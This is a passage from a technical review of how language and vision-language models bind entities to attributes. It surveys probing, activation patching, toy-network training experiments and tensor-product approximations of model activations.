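Retrieval contributes to these failures too. Huang and colleagues' earlier work found that an image model's patch tokens can keep most pairings in a crowded picture, which suggests that the information is often available. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. They then trained the model to give the coordinates, colour and shape of each object in turn before answering. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, it could still count 11 to 15 objects well, while a version trained to answer directly dropped to 0%. Neither version had seen totals above 10 in training, so working through the objects one at a time clearly helped, although the direct version may have failed because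 it had learned never to answer with a number above 10.

### Results from newer models

The failures of 2024 are a poor guide to current models, and so are recent papers that test older or smaller ones. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) tested three lightweight Google models in August 2025, without extended reasoning, on pictures with 4 to 256 items. Error rates were 40% to 50% in the hardest searches. Guessing would give 50% errors, and in some conditions the models nearly always answered "present" or nearly always "absent". The models also missed about half the targets among 256 items when only texture set the target apart. That task doesn't require combining features, so crowding or image resolution probably caused some of the errors.

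Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, compared several generations of models in June 2026. The task was to say whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking | 98% |
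| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

All the models scored perfectly when colour alone identified the target. In the harder task, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each added letter when the target was present, much as people take longer to search a fuller picture. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used about five tokens in total, so high accuracy doesn't always require a long written search. Wick did not test pictures with more than 32 items, so we don't know whether these models would fail on more crowded ones.

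Models show a similar improvement on text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested how well people and models keep track of entities in stories. Both became less accurate as the situations grew more complex, but the drop was smaller in larger models and absent in contemporary models with 70 billion parameters, which were more accurate than people.

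## Testing whether one token can hold two bindings

Most of the experiments so far relied on the model storing each entity's information at a separate token, so that an attention head could select the right one. When one vector holds facts about two entities, selecting a token can't separate them, and tags combined by addition don't preserve which fact belongs to which entity.

Two entities can still share a vector if the model uses different directions for each. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, call such a set of directions a slot. Take a vector of four numbers, where the first two record whether the current character is tall or cool, and the last two record the same about the previous character. At the end of each text, the vector is:

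"Alice is tall. Bob is cool." (0, 1, 1, 0)

"Alice is cool. Bob is tall." (1, 0, 0, 1)

The slots keep the two texts apart, much as the roles in a tensor product would.

### A probe with several sets of directions

An ordinary linear probe learns one direction for "tall" and could miss a second direction that the model uses for the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe, which learns several sets of directions and when to use each. They don't specify in advance what each set is for.

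The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's description implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They took the activations at the full stop of every sentence, from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. At each full stop, the probe predicts the trait of every character introduced so far, which comes to 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 predictions per prompt.

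Let h_t be the activation at full stop t. Each slot k has a linear classifier W_k that gives every trait a score, and each character e has a router R_e that decides how much weight to give each slot:

z_k,t = W_kᵀ h_t

α_e,t = softmax(R_eᵀ h_t)

p_e,t = softmax(Σ_k α_e,t,k z_k,t)

The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so p_e,t is a probability for each trait. Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together to minimise the loss

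L = −Σ_e Σ_(t ≥ t_e) log p_e,t(y_e)

where y_e is the character's true trait and t_e is the first full stop in that character's description. All the characters share the same classifiers. If one slot works for Alice's trait at Bob's tokens and also for Bob's trait at Carol's tokens, the model must be using a similar code in both places.

The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. They also trained versions for two other models:

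| Slots in the probe | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

These averages look low because most of the predictions are about characters from much earlier in the text. Only 32 of the 144 concern the current character, and 28 concern the one before. With a single slot, the router has only one option, so the probe must predict the same trait for every character. If the traits were equally common, always predicting the current character's trait would score about 27%. A probe that predicted both the current and previous characters' traits perfectly, and guessed the rest, would score about 46%. The measured scores for one and two slots are close to these figures.

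The four-slot probe for Qwen3-32B specialised in the same way. One slot predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly, and another predicted the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply for characters introduced earlier, except for the first one in the list, whose trait could still be predicted far into the text. Training a separate classifier for every combination of token and character gave the same pattern, so the shared slots did not cause it.

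### How separate the two slots are

The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of only 0.11, which means that the two classifiers read from nearly unrelated directions. To compare the slots' internal structure, the researchers measured how similar the weights for every pair of traits were within each slot, then correlated the two lists of similarities. This second-order correlation was 0.34, but it would be close to 1 if the prior-entity slot were just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

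Both numbers describe the probe's weights, which are not quite the same as the model's own directions. The weights depend on what the probe has to ignore as well as on what it reads, and noise in them would also lower the second-order correlation.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar separation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In dialogues, the directions for the present speaker's emotions were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's emotions. The two sets had very similar internal structure, unlike the slots in Qwen3-32B. The studies differ in model, subject and method, so it isn't clear what explains this difference in structure.

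In both studies, the codes are relative to the current speaker or entity. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for whoever is speaking and whoever is not, but no separate directions for the user and the assistant. When Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, the same current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared. In both the user's and the assistant's turns, another slot held characters that the same speaker had described earlier.

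### When the model uses the prior-entity slot

To test whether Qwen3-32B uses the second slot, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to lists of six characters, with sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." They asked four kinds of question, with 200 prompts for each, and changed the activations either at a character's own tokens or at the next character's.

| Question | Change at the character's own tokens | Change at the next character's tokens |
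|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Answer shifts as predicted |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | "Yes" becomes likelier whichever way the change goes | Answer shifts as predicted |
| Is anyone tall? | Answer shifts to "yes" | Virtually no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Answer shifts to the other name | No effect |

For the first question, the researchers made a second prompt in which Alice and Carol trade places, so that David comes after Alice. The sentences about Bob and David are identical in both prompts, and only the characters before them differ. Patching the activations at those two sentences from the second prompt into the first still pushed the model's answer from Bob towards David. The effect was larger for keys than for values, which suggests that attention heads attend to the token where the previous character is Alice and then copy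 the name from it.

Patching would not work for the question about opposite traits. If Alice were uncool in the second prompt, the activations at Bob's "cool" might already contain the model's conclusion that the two conflict. The researchers instead added a small vector at "cool":

Δ = 0.1 × [v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall)]

Here v_prior(x) is the average activation at a character's trait word when the previous character has trait x. Adding Δ made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to report one. This worked only on the input to the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Changing the keys and values had no such effect, so the model seems to compare the two characters at Bob's token.

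For the question of whether anyone is tall, the researchers patched activations from a prompt in which Alice is tall into one in which she is funny. Patching Bob's tokens changed nothing, although one mention of a tall character anywhere should be enough for a "yes". The result for the question asking for the tall character's name is slightly weaker evidence, because Alice's tokens still had their original content and could have outweighed the patch.

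Ignoring the prior-entity slot may help the model here. If an attention head searched both slots for "tall" and copied the name at the token it found, it could attend to Bob's tokens and give the wrong name.

### Decodable information that goes unused

The previous character's trait is readable at Bob's tokens, and the model uses it when detecting a conflict but not when answering whether anyone is tall. Whether the model uses this information therefore depends on the question, so a researcher who tested only one of these questions could not generalize from the result.

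Probes can also recover the correct answer when the model gets it wrong. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the correct value in 74% of cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. But the probe's training included the right answers, so it may combine signals in a way the model never learned to.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a token is irrelevant. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the tokens showing objects with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the model's count. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens changed the count, even though probe accuracy was poor.

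A probe's weights can't settle the question either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations behind a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of learned features. Removing 23 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 10.5% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%.

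### Two people and one object

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that seem to require two bindings at one token:

Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

When the model reads "Alice prepares", it doesn't yet know what Alice prepares. It finds out at "food", where it also learns what Bob consumes. If it only added up the names and verbs at each object, it would get

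food: Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks: Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

and these two sums are identical. Qwen3-32B's two slots don't obviously solve this, because the model also has to keep each person with the right verb.

The researchers wrote 100 such texts and gave each one four endings, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", for the model to complete with an object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that stores just one of the two facts at each object and guesses the rest would score 75%, so only scores well above 75% suggest that the model stores both.

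Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and within each family the more capable model always did better.

Two controls show that the facts were not too hard. When each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food", most models were almost perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can store each fact at a different name.

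Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from storing two bindings at one token. But both controls have simpler grammar. A model could read "Alice prepares" as a complete clause, as in "Alice prepares and Bob watches", and link only Bob to the food. It would then correctly answer the questions about consuming and guess on the others, which also gives 75%. The controls can't distinguish this misreading from difficulty storing two bindings at one token.

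### What the newer models might be doing

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro only through their answers, so the results don't show how these models succeed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The model might build one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", and store both at the token "food". It might put each person and verb in a separate slot. Or it might store one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop, so that neither token has to hold both.

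A model could also succeed without storing both facts at the object, for example by tagging words by sentence. The second "prepares" would then hold Bob's name and the tag for sentence two, and "drinks" would hold the same tag. To find what Bob prepares, the model would use "Bob" and "prepares" to find the tag, then use the tag to find "drinks". It could also use elimination, because the other three facts follow from the fact that Alice prepares food.

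The route through sentence tags would fit what Tang and colleagues found in stories with changing facts, where models gather the relevant information once the question is clear. This route requires two lookups in a row, which some recent models can do without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that require combining two known facts. The explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse on the same tests than the older Claude Opus 4, at 31%. However, those questions used facts from training, and looking up facts in the prompt may be easier.

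Researchers could tell these explanations apart by patching "food" and the full stop separately in a model that passes the test. If the model stores both facts at "food", patching that token alone should change the answers about both people.

In all these tests, the model had to answer immediately. A model that can write first may restate the text as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", which gives each fact its own tokens and removes the need to store two bindings in one place.

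## Checking whether the mechanism holds across model sizes, training data and images

An intervention on one model shows how that model works, but the result might depend on the model's size, training data or random seed. Repeating the intervention on other model families and seeds can rule out that the result was an accident of one training run. Repeating it on checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) shows when the mechanism appears and what came before it. Training the same network on different data can show what causes the mechanism, and switching from text to images tests whether it depends on word order.

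Feng and Steinhardt had already exchanged tags in several model families and tasks. But released models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows why a mechanism developed. The best evidence about causes therefore comes from toy networks that researchers train themselves. Researchers use experiments on large models to test whether the findings carry over. Agreement between models also proves little if they were all tested on the same flawed task.

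### How varied the training data must be

Li and Webb trained toy networks from scratch, mostly using the GPT-2 Small architecture with about 90 million parameters. In their main task, the prompt gives one example of a rule and the start of a second example, which the network must complete. For example, "cat dog cat, sun hat" should be followed by "sun" (the pattern ABA), and "cat dog dog, sun hat" by "hat" (ABB). The real prompts used arbitrary tokens, newly drawn each time.

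The researchers used a mean intervention to test whether a network represented the rule separately from the words. They took the average difference in activations between the two rules and added it to every layer at the third token of the example in a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this made the network give the other rule's answer.

The second task requires binding. A sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" lists two pairs and then a name, and the network has to answer "tall". The researchers applied the mean intervention at the final name, which is the query position. They exchanged the average activation for queries about the first entity with the average for queries about the second. If the network stores the pair's tag there, this exchange should make it give the other person's attribute. The researchers estimated the averages from half of the entities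 and tested the exchange on the other half, so a changed answer could not depend on anything specific to the names used for the averages.

| Task and what varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: training examples | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Rules: vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | Close to 100% |
| Rules: number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
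| Rules: tokens that always fill the same role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |
| Binding: vocabulary | 5 tokens | 23% | All larger sizes tested | At or near 100% |
| Binding: tokens that are always entities or always attributes | All | 44% | None | 100% |

The rows for networks trained on only 200 examples are less informative because those networks never learned to handle new prompts, so they had no general mechanism to find. Networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules did solve new prompts, but their flip rate was only 5%, so they had learned a method that worked without the representation the test looks for. Adding rules raised the flip rate, but the ten rules also used longer patterns than the original two.

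The flip rates in the rows on fixed roles are harder to interpret. In the rule task, the researchers measured them on prompts that reversed the roles from training. With a small vocabulary, the most biased networks failed such prompts even without an intervention, so a low flip rate could reflect a general failure at the task. The 44% in the binding task is also ambiguous, because a network that lost track of the pairs and guessed between the two attributes would flip about half the time.

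Networks with small vocabularies also developed the mechanism if training continued long after they had mastered the task. At a vocabulary of 50, a network with 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy first levelled off, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with 0.5 million parameters took longer to learn the task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it had. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. In the released models that Feng and Steinhardt tested, however, tag exchanges worked better as size increased, so size alone does not predict what a model will learn.

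The transformer's design made little difference. Flip rates on the rule task were still between about 90% and 100% after removing features that seem useful for handling symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values. A network with no attention reached 100% on both tasks, though it took about twice as long to learn the rules. But these inputs had only five tokens in fixed positions, so a network without attention could learn what to do at each position. That would not help with ordinary text, where names can appear anywhere.

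The fixed places also limit what can be concluded about tags from the binding result. In a further test, the researchers compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both is "friendly", but patching two first-layer heads from one prompt to the other pushed the network towards "tall". Those heads carried Alice's place in the list rather than her name or the answer. The tag in this toy network is therefore an ordering ID, or perhaps just a token position, since the two always coincide here.

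### From a shortcut to following variables

Checkpoints can show how a mechanism develops within a single network. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a toy transformer of 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and end with a query for the value of z. The network has to follow up to four assignments to find that value.

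Learning went through three phases:

1. Up to step 800, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%.
2. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, accuracy jumped to 56%. The network mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second.
3. From about step 34,000, it learned to follow the variables, and it eventually exceeded 99.9%.

The network reached 56% accuracy by using a shortcut, not by partly learning to bind. The researchers' program generator favoured long chains of assignments, which tend to start near the top, so the first line often held the answer.

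To see when the network began following variables, the researchers changed the starting number, for instance from 8 to 3, and patched activations from the changed program into the original at successive checkpoints. In the finished network, the number usually moved along the chain from the "8" to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the question, mostly in layers 6 to 10. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused the same code for different links.

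The network never lost its first-line shortcut: when the answer was on line 1, it still sent the answer straight to the last token in an early layer, and patching there worked more than 80% of the time throughout training. A researcher who tested only these programs would conclude that the model ignores variables, and would miss the shortcut by testing only the others.

The finished network also seems to bind without an abstract tag. At the token "8" in b = 8, the researchers found one group of directions that represents the number and another that represents the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. A token that holds both a value and its variable's name resembles the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in multiple-choice questions.

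### How image training changes the handling of text

Training on pictures may change how a model retrieves facts from text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (February 2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by a second list that assigns an item to each shape. Asked about "red", the network has to find the circle and then the circle's item. The training lists had at most eight objects, and the test lists were longer. For some networks, the researchers replaced the first list with pictures of the shapes, then returned to text.

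To find which mechanism each network used, they followed Gur-Arieh and colleagues in patching activations between prompts for which order and content predict different answers.

| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | Order |
| Text, with filler tokens between pairs | 57.5% | Mostly order |
| Images, then text | 69.5% | Content |
| Images, then text with filler tokens | 83.6% | Content |

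Buzeta and colleagues found that every text-only network relied on order and every image-trained network they analysed relied on content. They call matching by content "symbolic", whereas Li and Webb use the word for tags that are independent of content, so the two papers' "symbolic mechanisms" are nearly opposites. Matching by content is closer to the lexical mechanism.

*Seeing to Generalize* proposes that because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, its position is a poor guide, so the network has to match colours and shapes instead. Matching by content can also work on a list of any length, while unfamiliar positions can disrupt a method that uses order. The paper's later conference abstract attributes the change only "in part" to this property of images.

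The filler tokens were a control for input length, because pictures take up many tokens and image training might help just by exposing the network to longer inputs. The researchers argue that filler alone raised accuracy less than images did. However, their training details show that the image-trained networks had first gone through the filler training too, along with an extra task of matching colours to shapes. The 12-point gap between 57.5% and 69.5% therefore reflects more than the effect of pictures, and it is uncertain, with standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points. A fairer comparison would use a text-only network with the same extra task and the same amount of training.

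The text-only networks did bind colours to shapes, using position as a shared tag, even though the researchers call this method a shortcut. At the colour in the question, the network copied the position of its match in the first list. It did the same at each shape in the second list, then used the last token to find the item with the same position. A probe could not read "red" at the token "circle", so a test that looked only for the colour there would wrongly suggest that the network had not bound the two. In the image-trained networks, a probe could read the colour at the shape. Some of these networks then used colour to find the item and others used shape, depending on the random seed and the image encoder.

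Large models show a similar but less clear difference. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, with their vision-language versions. The ratio of content matching to order was higher in the vision-language versions, rising from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. These results are consistent with the toy result but don't confirm its cause, because the released models in each pair may differ in more than image training.

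### Tags shared by image patches and words

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a language model processes these vectors alongside the words. An object's features appear in the same patches, but the model still has to connect those patches with words that describe the object.

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, repeated the tag exchange on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. In one example, the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model is asked what the sphere contains. The text never mentions a sphere, so the model has to link the sphere's image patches to "green object", and "green object" to "P".

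Exchanging the tags on either the two objects' patches or the items reduced accuracy from 100% to at most 5%. Exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 95%, while random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers had estimated the differences between tags from other shapes, colours and letters, so patches and words seem to share a system of tags that works for new objects.

Exchanging the tags on the colour words changed nothing. The researchers had predicted this because the object and its item would still match, but the result would look the same if the exchange had not affected the colour words at all. The objects were also always in the same two places, so the tag could record only an object's position.

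Assouel and colleagues found evidence for such location tags, which they call position IDs, in seven vision-language models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They traced how each model names the object missing from a caption, a task they also used with crowded pictures. One group of attention heads finds the locations of the objects already mentioned, another selects the missing object's location, and a third uses that location to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

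Assouel and colleagues tested all three groups of heads on realistic computer-generated scenes with two animals. Replacing the left animal's tag with the right animal's, or the reverse, changed the answer as predicted in more than 79% of cases for every model and group. This is a best case, because they chose the strength of the change and the number of heads that worked best. In an earlier version of the study, they swapped tags in the keys of image patches in Qwen2-VL-7B. This worked 93% to 99% of the time in the layers where the model retrieves features, but much less often in earlier layers.

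The tags differ between model families. When the researchers moved a group of four objects around a larger grid, the Qwen models clearly represented an object's place relative to the others. The LLaVA models showed this less clearly, perhaps because they represent positions differently or had much less training data.

Position IDs also carry over between tasks. When the researchers added tags estimated from descriptions, the model gave better answers to questions such as which colour is directly above the red object. But they added the tag for the correct object, which gave the model the location it was supposed to work out. The improvement therefore shows that both tasks can use the same tags, but isn't evidence that the model became better at spatial reasoning.

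*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces most of the location signal to the image encoder and a smaller part to the language model. Strengthening the signal corrected binding failures in natural images. Binding by order in text and binding by location in images may therefore look alike inside the language model but have different origins.

### When the tag contains a symbol

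Tags in images do not have to encode location. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures with four rows, each containing one object and a symbol such as & or @. The symbols changed rows from picture to picture, so a row's position did not determine its symbol.

The researchers then moved the activations at objects' patches between pictures. For example, they might move the activations for a green square from row @ of one picture to row & of another. When asked what was in row @, the model still answered "green square", even though the square was now next to &. Its answers followed the original symbol 98% of the time and the new one 2% of the time. The researchers call the tag that moves with the object a Grounding ID.

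An arbitrary tag, a location or a copy of the symbol could each explain this result. To distinguish these explanations, Hasani and colleagues patched objects into pictures with different symbols, such as + and %, and asked about the original &. Among cases where the model had correctly answered "none" before the patch, it named the transferred object 86% of the time. The patches must have carried information about "&" itself, since it appeared nowhere in the new picture. They conclude that Grounding IDs are closer to lexical binding than to Feng and Steinhardt's content-independent tags.

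Models can also make fewer errors when symbols and dividing lines are added to a picture and the same symbols are added to the prompt. In pictures of 20 objects, the share of Qwen's reported objects that were actually there rose from 14% to 65%. Symbols in the prompt alone gave 29%, and symbols in the picture alone gave 39%. The prompt in this test also told the model to work through the picture row by row, which may explain part of the gain. GPT-4o's accuracy in visual search rose from 49% to 81%, though nobody can check whether it uses the same tags internally. But when Qwen had to say whether a given object was in a photograph, dividing the photograph into a grid lowered its accuracy from about 90% to 86% on the easiest set of questions, partly because some objects crossed the lines.

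Content also matters when a word such as "image" or "text" refers to a whole section of the input. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how 11 models connect such words to the right source. The models used both the special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends and the kind of content between them. When the two conflicted, the models generally relied more on the content, although this depended on how strong the content cues were.

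## Fitting a tensor product to a model's activations

Most of the interventions so far changed one part of an activation, such as a tag, and left the rest unexplained. Under Smolensky's tensor product hypothesis, the whole vector should equal the sum of its role-filler pairs. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues tested this with DISCOVER (for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). They approximated a network's activations with tensor products, replaced the originals with these approximations, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

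### Building the imitation

The simplest case is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector E of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes out the reversed list from E alone, so E must contain both the letters and their order. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and the roles. The fillers are the letters. The roles are a guess about how the network labels their places, and each such guess is a role scheme.
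2. Give every letter a vector f and every role a vector r, and build a linearly transformed tensor product: E_TPR = W (Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b
3. Adjust f, r, W and b until E_TPR is as close as possible to E, measured by the mean squared error. The network itself does not change.
4. Give the decoder E_TPR instead of E, using new lists. The score, called approximation accuracy, is the share of lists for which the decoder's whole output is correct.

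The letter and role vectors have 20 numbers each, so their outer product has 400 entries. The matrix W compresses these to 64 to match the size of the model's activations. It also allows for a network that uses the same code with its axes stretched or rotated.

Once the researchers have chosen the roles, the formula is quite restrictive. If the roles are "first", "second" and so on, the imitation has to satisfy

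E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

because "Q first" and "S second" cancel. Nothing forces a nonlinear network to obey this rule, so a good fit is not guaranteed.

### How the choice of roles affects the fit

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. The paper's lists contained digits, but the table uses letters to show the roles. Interleaving means taking items alternately from the left and right ends.

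| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Bidirectional | Both of these | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Bag of words | Present | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

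The best scheme depends on the network's task. A network that sorts digits can ignore their original order, so a bag-of-words scheme approximates it almost as well as any other.

The bidirectional scheme scores highest in every case partly because it includes the other two position schemes. It can fit a network that only counts from the left by giving the same vector to all roles with the same left-hand position. A high score therefore means that the fitted tensor product contains everything the decoder needs, but the network may not make every distinction in the scheme. The 2026 study did not look for the simplest adequate code, which would require removing distinctions until the score fell.

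A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack a regular code or the researchers may have chosen the wrong roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network that turns commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The best role scheme they designed by hand scored 44%. When they trained a second network to choose the roles, the score rose to 94.83%. The original network had a regular code that none of the hand-designed schemes matched. One learned role, for example, was for the word just before "after", which is where a command says how many times to repeat an action.

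The same study made the first edits based on such a fit. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role and added the one for "around", the decoder usually produced the actions for "jump around left".

### Several pairs in one vector

McCoy and colleagues extended the letter experiments to transformers and two other kinds of network. In an ordinary transformer, each letter has its own token, so one role-filler pair per vector is enough for the imitation. The researchers therefore also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can read only the vector at the first letter, so that vector has to hold the whole list of up to six letters.

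With bidirectional roles, the imitation of the bottleneck transformer averaged 0.973 on reversing and above 0.99 on copying and interleaving. Imitations of the other networks all averaged above 0.99. The number of roles doesn't explain this success, since the neighbour scheme has 729 roles to the bidirectional scheme's 21 and did worse every time.

The full stop is a natural place to look for several pairs in one vector in a language model, because it is the first token at which the model has processed the entire sentence. The researchers took activations at full stops from five layers in each of seven models, ranging from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. These models have no decoder that reconstructs a sentence from its full stop, so the researchers trained a six-layer transformer to do this. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. The decoder reconstructed sentences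 such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It usually recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of longer sentences with varied grammar.

They then ran this decoder on the imitations. For the short sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) were enough for a perfect score. For the lists, 12 bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real activations, while 301 roles defined by the preceding word did much worse.

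The longer sentences allowed a comparison between linear order and syntactic roles, which describe a word's place in the grammatical tree, such as an adjective that belongs to the subject. Linear order fitted substantially better. This could have been because the decoder had to output the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to output the grammatical tree instead. Linear order still fitted best. The full stop's activation therefore seems to store words mainly by their linear position, and the new decoders probably derived the grammar from that.

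These vectors seem to hold more information than the full stops that Bogdan and Lindsey studied, from which the traits of earlier characters were often hard to decode. The two results could both be right, because the texts here were shorter and a six-layer decoder can extract information that a linear probe misses. The experiment doesn't show that the language models themselves use the information in the full stop, since a separate network decoded it.

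### Replacing the activations of a language model

To test that, McCoy and colleagues had a language model answer from the imitation. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks:

- arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past tense to present
- turning statements into questions

They replaced the activations at every token of the problem in all 25 layers, and left only those for the fixed instructions unchanged.

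In the most successful role scheme, each token stores its own word and all the words before it. Each stored word's role combines its place in the sentence with the place of the token that stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the token "helped" stores three word-role pairs, one each for "The", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" at that token is "subject noun, stored at the verb", and "spy" has a different role at "poet". These combined roles let a word affect different tokens in different ways, much as attention does.

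This scheme gave the best fit on all six tasks. The model's own accuracy and its average accuracy with the imitation differed most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. The same task-specific roles did worse when each token held only its own pair, which is evidence that GPT-OSS-20b keeps several pairs at one token. Schemes based on linear order fit nearly as well on the three grammar tasks.

The accuracy figures measure how often answers are correct, which doesn't establish how often the imitation gives the same answer as the model. GPT-OSS-20b solved 76% of the syllogisms, and an imitation could also solve 76% while getting different ones right.

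The imitation is also given roles that the model has to work out from the text. For each task, the researchers wrote an algorithm that assigns these roles, for example by identifying the subject of a sentence or the list that a letter belongs to. The experiment shows that the model can produce its answers from such a code, but not how it builds the code. Transformers don't normally have a component that computes outer products, and the researchers do not claim that GPT-OSS-20b computes them. They also assumed the same pairs in every layer, although some layers may contain only part of that information.

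Even a perfect fit would not identify one engineered scheme, because all the major VSAs are special cases of the linearly transformed tensor product.

### Moving one adjective

If an activation is a sum of pairs, a researcher can replace one pair and leave the others as they are. Take the sentence "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Let the vector for "clever" be (2, 1), the role "object adjective" be (1, −1), and the role "subject adjective" be (1, 1). Suppose all the other words together contribute a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The edit then goes as follows:

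| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The other words | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| "Clever" as object adjective | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Code for the original sentence | (3, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Subtract "clever" as object adjective | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Add "clever" as subject adjective, rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 4) |

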